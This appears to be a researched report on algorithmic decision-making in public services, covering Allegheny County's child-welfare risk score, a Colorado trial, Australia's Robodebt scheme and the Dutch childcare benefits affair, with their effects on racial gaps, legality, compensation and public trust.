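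Staff were better at recognising when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. These decisions look sound in hindsight, because the agency later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. When a score was too high, staff showed no clear tendency to discount it, except at the top of the scale.

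De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff still had the call and the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners hired since then may be less able to do without it. The fault was also easier to spot than a badly chosen weight or a biased proxy, because anyone who opened the file could see the missing history. The researchers suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped staff notice the fault itself, but might also have led them to stop checking the original records.

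### The racial gap before and after

About 13% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but roughly half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the tool had changed the gap in how staff treated Black and white families. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data consulting company.

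Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or about 31%. The investigation rate for reports involving Black children fell by about four points, while the rate for white children hardly changed.

The gap narrowed most among high-risk reports, by 6.0 points or 65%, which suggests that the default caused much of the narrowing. Staff began investigating more white families in that group. The improvement among high-risk reports lasted, but the overall gap widened again after falling sharply in 2016.

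For removals, the researchers could allow for other changes in the county by adding a control group, because the county has to investigate every abuse report whatever its score. They measured the gap as the difference between Black and white children in the share of reports followed by a removal within three months:

effect of the tool = change in the gap for neglect reports − change in the gap for abuse reports

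The gap for abuse reports barely changed. The tool's estimated effect was a 1.7-point reduction in the gap for neglect reports, or 48% of the original 3.5 points. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive at best, although a simple before-and-after comparison gave a similar reduction of 1.9 points. Abuse reports cannot serve as a control group for the screening result, because staff investigated all of them both before and after the launch.

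A smaller gap would not be an improvement if staff achieved it by leaving children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a false negative whenever staff closed a report and a court removed a child within six months. False negatives fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% in both groups. The false negative figures are encouraging, but they rely on the same proxy as the tool, which is removal by a court. The researchers argue that the trend should still be informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts wrongly remove children.

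The earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford was less favourable. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children before the tool's launch with 34,000 after it. Investigations became more likely to lead to further action or to be followed by a new report within 60 days, which they took as a sign of greater accuracy. Part of this gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions to close a report may have become slightly less accurate. The county changed other rules at the same time, including the ages at which a child must receive a home visit before staff can close a report.

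Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that the launch halted a decline in the share of children investigated, especially Black children. If investigations of Black children were already becoming less common, comparing averages before and after the launch could make the tool appear to have caused a decline that began earlier. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the racial gap before the launch.

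Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked instead what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. After the county supplied corrected data, the same team repeated the analysis, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, report:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
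| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the tool was not designed to decide alone, but the simulation still gives some idea of what the staff contribute. In the original analysis, the tool was also 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

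In the corrected data the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the launch, compared with 3.3 in the later study. One analysis counts children from 2015 onwards and the other counts reports from 2010 onwards. Both put the gap after the launch at between seven and eight points, so the size of the improvement depends largely on the gap before the launch. Staff with the tool probably produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone, but it is less certain that they did much better than staff had done without it.

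### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies measured whether children came to less harm. Grimon and Mills measured this in a trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five workers there meet each weekday to discuss new reports and investigate around 30% of them. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomly selected the households for which teams could look up a risk score. Teams did not have to consult the score, and it set no default decision, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

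Children in households with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall or simply pick the families with the highest scores.

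Grimon and Mills think the score helped the Colorado teams by summarising the family's history, which left more time to discuss the new allegation. The tool had no information about that allegation, so the teams and the algorithm relied on largely different facts. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner already considered most of what went into the PSA. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score made better decisions than the score would have made alone, though they had to infer how the score would have done, as in Dane County.

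This is the best evidence so far that a risk score can help staff protect children, but it comes from a single trial. The result for the index only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine its six measures. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about racial gaps in a county like Allegheny. Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the trial's scores and random assignments. Grimon and Mills cite a similar trial at another agency, but it was too small to detect effects on children's outcomes.

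Other research makes a large effect somewhat surprising. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on old data and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. The scores could still help if the few decisions they changed were the important ones.

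### Poverty, secrecy and the Hackney lawsuit

Critics of the tool argue that it builds on records that were already unfair. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites the argument that child protection agencies already watch some families too closely and that tools such as the AFST absorb the resulting bias. The county may hold many records on a parent who relies on public services but none on a parent who pays a private clinic for addiction treatment. The first version of the tool used public welfare and behavioural health records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the concern that families could suffer for asking the government for help.

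They did find that staff were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families in poor neighbourhoods than those elsewhere. This is somewhat reassuring about the staff, but it does not show whether poverty raises the score.

Families also have no practical way to challenge a score. Only the screening office sees it, which should keep it from influencing the investigator but also means that a family with a wrong score in 2017 could not have discovered the error. By contrast, APPR tells courts to give PSA scores to defendants and their lawyers.

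Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, have taken the objection about disability to court. Ward (2024) describes their complaint in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. In October 2021 a hospital admitted their baby daughter with dehydration and malnutrition. Someone reported to the state hotline that the parents had intellectual disabilities and were struggling to feed her often enough, and in November the county placed her in foster care. The Hackneys say that they fed her properly, sought medical help when she refused her bottle, and lost her because of their disabilities. The county declined to comment.

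The Hackneys sued in 2024, and on 31 March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (2026). The defendants are the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, who had argued that the Hackneys could not sue them for their actions. The ruling does not decide whether the county discriminated.

The tool's part in the case is uncertain. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that the Hackneys wondered whether their disabilities had counted against them and then learned that the agency used the AFST. According to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, the label reached someone who was not supposed to know it. But a hospital's concerns about a malnourished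 baby might well have led to an investigation without any score. NCCPR also cites an Associated Press report that the Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people, but doubts the inquiry is still active.

Allegheny County says the tool is there to "support, not replace" professional judgement and lets staff use data they would not have time to review by hand. The faulty-score study partly supports the first claim, since staff often did use their own judgement. This is less reassuring for a family that cannot see the score, because the screener and supervisor can correct only the mistakes they notice.

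### Checks before the launch, and trust

The county did more checking in advance than most users of risk scores. It chose the developers through an open competition in 2014, consulted the community, and invited bids to evaluate the tool in 2015, a year before staff began using it. One contract paid for a study, published in 2018, of how the tool affected screeners' work, and another paid for the Stanford evaluation. Because the county planned these studies early, someone outside the development team would examine the results, although neither study could prevent the launch of a bad tool.

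The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. The county published a response and calls the review independent, though one member of the development team worked at the same university as Dare. The reviewers' main reason is now open to question because Stapleton and colleagues have withdrawn any conclusion about whether the tool is more accurate than staff.

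No survey seems to have measured whether these checks changed residents' trust in the agency. The nearest evidence is on families' views of such tools in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite interviews and workshops by Brown and colleagues, in which people's comfort with algorithms depended on their general distrust of the child welfare system and on how staff would communicate risk to families. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. Both findings suggest that families' trust may depend more on how the agency has treated them and whether anyone explains the score to them than on a favourable ethics report.

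Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using a child protection algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity.

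## Robodebt in Australia: debts raised without human checking

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran a scheme that Australians called Robodebt. It compared the income people had declared with tax records. If the two did not match and nobody explained the difference, the computer raised a debt. In Allegheny County, a screener who doubted a score could open the family's records and ask a supervisor to close the report. Most Australians who received a wrong welfare debt had no official in a similar role to check it.

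The public inquiry into Robodebt described it as "a system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It did not use a risk score or a model that learned from data. DHS had matched the same kinds of records for years, but staff had investigated mismatches before raising debts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers it a stretch even to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because the main change was "withdrawing human investigation and oversight". The case therefore gives some idea of what the staff had contributed.

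### How averaging created debts

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax data contained only the total that an employer had paid over a stated period, which could be the whole financial year. The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and its overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), explains how DHS filled the gap. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the computer spread the total evenly:

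averaged fortnightly income = employer's total ÷ fortnights in the stated period

Suppose a woman earns A$20,800 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June while earning nothing. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 over each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

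| Per fortnight, January to June | On actual income | On averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$275 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$325 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$4,225, although the woman declared her income correctly and owes nothing. DHS added a 10% penalty to such debts, which would bring the demand to about A$4,650.

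The error depends on the employment dates reported. If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the computer would have divided her pay by 13 fortnights and put all of it in the months before she claimed. Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but Carney notes that the vast majority of Centrelink's clients had fluctuating earnings. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who concealed earnings of A$1,300 in each of three fortnights would have an average income of A$150 a fortnight, which under these rules is too low to reduce the benefit.

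The flaw was easy to see. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, recalls thinking in 2017 that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

### Who checked, and who had to prove what

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment | 20,000 notices a week from late 2016 |
| Who checked | A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient | In most cases, nobody |
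| Who had to find proof | The officer, who could require details from employers | The recipient, for work up to about five years earlier |
| Use of averaging | Limited, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if DHS had no other information it accepted |
| If the mismatch remained unexplained | The officer asked the employer for more precise records | The computer averaged the income and raised a debt |

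The debt stood unless the recipient overturned it, which could require payslips from a company that no longer existed. The Department of Human Services (DHS) website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

DHS had good reason to expect that many people would not reply, because only about 40% of people made contact in pilots in 2015. Some former recipients had moved house since giving DHS their address. Staff also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

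Replying to the first letter did not always help. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and some confirmed both because the yearly total was correct. DHS averaged the total anyway, and no one had warned these people that this could happen.

The government had expected the wider measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many a year as staff had been reviewing. But staff had already picked out the most promising files, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The additional cases were therefore likely to be weaker, and got less scrutiny.

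Hiring more staff would not by itself have solved the problem. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide by DHS's successor, Services Australia, lists several versions of the scheme. In the first, a manual version that began in 2015, staff still used the tax figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. DHS later hired many more staff because the online system worked so badly, but averaging continued. The useful check had been that officers had to find out what someone had really earned, and officers who only applied the averaging rule did not do this.

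### Lawyers without the power to stop it

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, under which entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that, according to DSS, the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It also said, falsely, that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

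In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the cabinet submission was being prepared. He was a general manager at DHS, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

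The Royal Commission also criticised Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services. He had seen the earlier advice about legislation, and the commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed.

Lawyers raised the problem again in August 2018, when an outside firm, Clayton Utz, gave DSS draft advice that the law did not permit averaging tax data to decide what someone was entitled to. DSS did not obtain a final version or act on the draft. A different in-house lawyer had earlier called averaging acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case, and the department made more use of that opinion. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

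### An Ombudsman's report that protected the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS at first supplied only the favourable opinion. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials provided the 2014 warning and said DHS had since dealt with it by letting recipients correct the tax data, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

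The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of DSS, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during this inquiry. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because key admissions they or others made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

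Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. By the end of the inquiry, the Ombudsman had both pieces of legal advice, which contradicted each other, and still decided not to question the scheme's legality. DHS staff contributed a good deal to the April 2017 report, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". But in most cases that information was a yearly total, which could not show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. Ministers cited the report against critics for years, so the Ombudsman's inquiry probably helped the scheme to last.

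### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to reconsider a debt. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Because DHS disagreed, it should have referred these rulings to DSS to consider an appeal. Instead, DHS corrected the debt in each case and otherwise ignored the ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

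Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 debts reached external review, or roughly 400 of the 794,000 he counts. Recipients first had to go through an internal review, and the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. Even if the tribunal had cancelled every debt it reviewed, almost all the others would have stood.

When a welfare recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady pay. The government also settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

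Carney asks what would have happened if income averaging had been inaccurate but legal. A court could not have stopped it for being unlawful, and neither the tribunal nor the Ombudsman had stopped it. He adds that similar controls have failed against welfare automation in other countries, citing research on the wrongful fraud accusations in the Netherlands.

### Refunds and two settlements

The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's latest judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people.

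In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to a second.

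Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million:

- A$475 million is for compensation, less A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal and some smaller costs.
- Up to A$13.5 million is for legal costs.
- Up to A$60 million is for running the payment scheme.

Under the settlement, people who repaid money on an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving further loss. Most others with an unlawful debt can get A$1,000 if they show it harmed them. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

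According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its share. In September, Parliament passed a law to stop the compensation from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

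SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion in unpaid debts that were cancelled. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, still close to what the government had hoped to save.

### Much testimony about trust, but no survey

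No survey seems to have measured how Robodebt changed people's trust in Centrelink or their willingness to claim benefits. The evidence on both comes from testimony. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses, received 1,099 submissions and concluded that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

Such testimony can show that the scheme did grave harm, but not how many people stopped trusting the agency. Witnesses at an inquiry are not a random sample of recipients, and no one asked them about their trust before the scheme began. Carney cites academic work on the loss of trust in government after Robodebt, but gives no figures.

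There is even less evidence on whether Robodebt discouraged people from claiming benefits. The Royal Commission found that some people did not want to ask former employers for payslips, in some cases because they were embarrassed to reveal that they had received benefits. That embarrassment might also keep people from claiming, but nobody seems to have tested this. Carney cites research showing that burdensome procedures reduce the use of public services such as social security, so this effect is plausible.

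About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, fewer than a third of the 433,000 with unlawful debts. Some may have wanted nothing more to do with Centrelink, and those who trusted it less after 2016 had good reason to. Others may have thought A$1,000 was not worth the trouble, or missed the notice, which came by post, email, text message or online inbox.

### Reforms passed and reforms promised

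The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. The government accepted the 56 numbered ones, some only in principle, and rejected the last, which would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. The main changes that bear on automated decisions had reached different stages by early December 2026:

| Reform | Status |
|---|---|
| A new tribunal can refer systemic problems to departments, which have three months to report what they did | In force |
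| A revived Administrative Review Council can inquire into such problems | In operation |
| Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose when they use personal data in significant automated decisions | Enacted, takes effect on 10 December 2026 |
| One legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear right to review and rules open to expert scrutiny | Promised, apparently not enacted |
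| A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Under consideration |

The government "accepted" the recommendations on the legal framework and the audit body, but the Royal Commission had asked it only to "consider" acting, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it agreed to consider it. The government also promised money to develop the framework, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. In April 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that nothing had changed, while new automated tools were arriving in aged care and disability support.

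Under the new privacy rule, people would learn that a computer had helped decide their case, but not how. A recipient like the woman with the A$20,800 might learn that DHS had used a program without learning that the program had averaged her pay.

The tribunal's new power addresses a weakness, because a ruling in one case can now lead to action on many. But it still depends on a suitable case reaching the tribunal, and the three months a department has to report is a long time for an automated system. At 20,000 notices a week, DHS would have sent another 260,000 in that time.

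Two later problems were early tests of the reforms. In 2024 the old tribunal ruled that DSS had apparently assigned someone's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, and the new tribunal made the issue its first referral, but the Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry. The other problem was that automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments had not complied with the law since April 2022. Carney writes that the tribunal did not detect this, and that the department responsible paused the cancellations only after belatedly recognising the error itself.

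## The Dutch childcare benefits affair and trust in government

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A risk score was one of its tools, but officials remained part of the process, unlike in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued wrong debts after removing them. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Because Dutch researchers regularly survey trust in government, it offers better evidence than Robodebt of how such a failure affects institutional trust.

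The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that parents on low incomes could get back up to 96% of their costs, and those on high incomes a third. The tax administration's benefits office pays in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends, so a mistake in a claim can become a debt.

### A score that came without reasons

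From 2013 to 2019 the benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which claims staff should check before payment. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020.

The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each month the model used the scorecard to give each new or changed claim a risk score between 0 and 1. If the examples came mainly from claims that staff had already chosen to check, the model had a selective labels problem.

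The score was used to select claims for staff to check. One employee said that staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month. The office told the Ombudsman that staff checked essentially all claims scoring above 0.8, plus those with the next highest scores. The office then withheld payment until an official had dealt with the claim, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In many cases, the office also asked the parent for documents.

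The official who checked a claim could not see which indicators had raised its score, and so had to search the whole file for a fault rather than ask about a specific concern, such as a suspiciously distant nursery. Parents could not find out what they were supposed to disprove. Amnesty reports that the office often did not answer their questions about missing evidence.

One indicator in the model was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. The tax administration said it had used this since 2013, though the surviving records go back only to March 2016. Not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so the common claim that it penalised dual nationality is wrong. Officials did, however, use dual nationality elsewhere.

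Nationality had some relevance to the benefit, because foreign parents had to be living in the country lawfully. But the model did not take lawful residence into account, so foreign parents with a valid residence permit received higher risk scores despite being fully entitled. The data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors.

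### How much of the checking came from the model

*Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, a 2022 study by the Netherlands' human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), compared the model with the office's other ways of selecting people. It covered all 527,838 recipients in 2014. "Foreign origin" means having a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or having immigrated since 1989.

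| Type of check, 2014 | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for the final settlement | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 |
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8 |
| Rule flagging large benefit payments | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 |
| Group fraud investigation | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 |
| Any of these | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 |

The model selected people of foreign origin about eight times as often as others, but it accounted for few of the checks. Among people who faced any of these checks, the model had selected only about one in eight of those of foreign origin and about one in 33 of those of Dutch origin.

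Removing nationality would not have closed the gap. The rule for large payments did not use nationality, yet it selected people of foreign origin over five times as often as people of Dutch origin. The model also selected 1.43% of dual nationals, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch origin, even though it counted both groups as Dutch. Other indicators must have produced that difference. The gaps in overall checking persisted when the institute compared parents with the same type of childcare or the same number of children, but it did not compare parents with similar incomes.

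Poverty and single parenthood probably explain part of it. According to an official analysis, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the people the model selected had a partner, compared with 86% of applicants. They also received, on average, nearly ten times as much social assistance as applicants did.

Amnesty's report calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair, which fits these figures. The 2014 figures do not support the stronger claim in Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), that the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents resulted from racial profiling in the algorithm. Still, the model may have had influence beyond the claims it selected. In April 2022 the government admitted to the Tweede Kamer (2022)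 that officials had also used the model's scores in group fraud investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament four months earlier.

### What turned a check into a disaster

Much of the harm came from what the tax office did after finding a fault, rather than from the checks themselves. For years, it treated small faults as grounds for reclaiming the entire childcare benefit.

Suppose a single mother has childcare costs of €10,000 and receives €9,000 in benefit. She should pay the other €1,000 herself but pays only €800. If the office cut her benefit in proportion, to 90% of the €9,800 paid for childcare, she would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would owe the full €9,000. The law also required the office to reclaim every debt in full, even in cases of hardship. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this approach until October 2019.

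The model made this worse because it was designed to flag incorrect claims, whether or not the parent had meant to cheat. Flagging the mother who was €200 short would therefore have counted as correct, and a more accurate model would have flagged more parents like her.

The office also labelled some people as having shown "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The mother would have had to repay €375 a month for two years. Between 2012 and 2019 the office applied the label automatically to anyone whose debt exceeded a set amount. Some 25,000 to 35,000 people received it, and a later sample suggested that it was wrong in about 94% of cases. This rule resembled Robodebt more than the risk model did, because the office presumed dishonesty from the size of a debt without anyone judging the parent's intentions.

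Group fraud investigations started from suspicions about childcare agencies. In 2013 the tax administration set up a special team, after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. When the team suspected an agency, officials investigated the parents who used it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officials looked up parents' nationalities and in two cases requested a list of all applicants with a particular nationality. People made these choices, so closer human involvement did not protect parents here. The table shows a larger gap for these investigations than for the model.

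Amnesty says the tax administration had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which also gave officials a reason to keep reclaiming money whether or not the accusations were right.

Outside checks worked better in the Netherlands than in Australia, but slowly. The Dutch Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits office's approach was disproportionately harsh, whereas the Australian Ombudsman's report that year helped protect Robodebt. The Dutch data protection authority received its first tip-off in April 2017. In July the tax administration wrongly told the authority that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The head of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the authority's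 chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled the authority several times, and the authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

### The SyRI ruling

By then, a court had stopped a different Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI allowed public bodies to combine data such as work, tax, debt, housing and benefits records, and used a risk model to identify people worth investigating for fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

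The Hague court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found SyRI unlawful largely because the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so outsiders could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, had let judges use a secret formula if they gave other reasons for the sentence.

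The court did not find that SyRI had in fact discriminated, since it lacked the information to decide. The government did not appeal. The ruling did not cover the childcare benefits model, which the tax administration shut down permanently in July 2020.

### Two inquiries and an unfinished repair

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*. The committee found that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and given parliament incomplete and incorrect information, according to Otjes in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal*. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election.

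A second inquiry reported in 2024 and assigned blame more widely. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, it found that cabinet and parliament had failed, agencies had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. The committee criticised members of parliament for passing bad laws, journalists for creating a fraud panic and the Council of State for approving the all-or-nothing approach after its consequences were known. It warned that the same thing could happen again.

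The number of known victims has grown. The government estimated 9,000 affected families in January 2021, and VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* gives a figure of 26,000 wrongly accused parents. NL Times reported that the authorities had recognised almost 38,000 people as affected by October 2024. Social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the affair. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that a promised review of all these removals would not go ahead for now.

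The government has finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as damage to their health. They can apply through the finance ministry's website or through SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October 2026 the government expected to miss that deadline, at a cost of about €200 million for each year of delay, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

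### Did the affair cause the fall in trust?

The national planning office, SCP, found that the share of the population giving the government a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021. When SCP asked why people had lost confidence, they often mentioned the affair and the stalled talks to form a new coalition. Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021) reports these results.

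However, October 2020 is a misleading starting point because confidence was still unusually high. It had risen from about 50% in January 2020 to well above 70% in April, as people rallied behind the government at the start of the pandemic. The 20-point fall left confidence only about four points below its January level.

Quarterly figures in Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* show the same pattern. The last row comes from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*.

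| Period | Trust parliament | Trust politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, mostly before the pandemic | 44% | 32% |
| Last quarter of 2020 | 58% | 43% |
| First quarter of 2021, government resigns | 53% | 40% |
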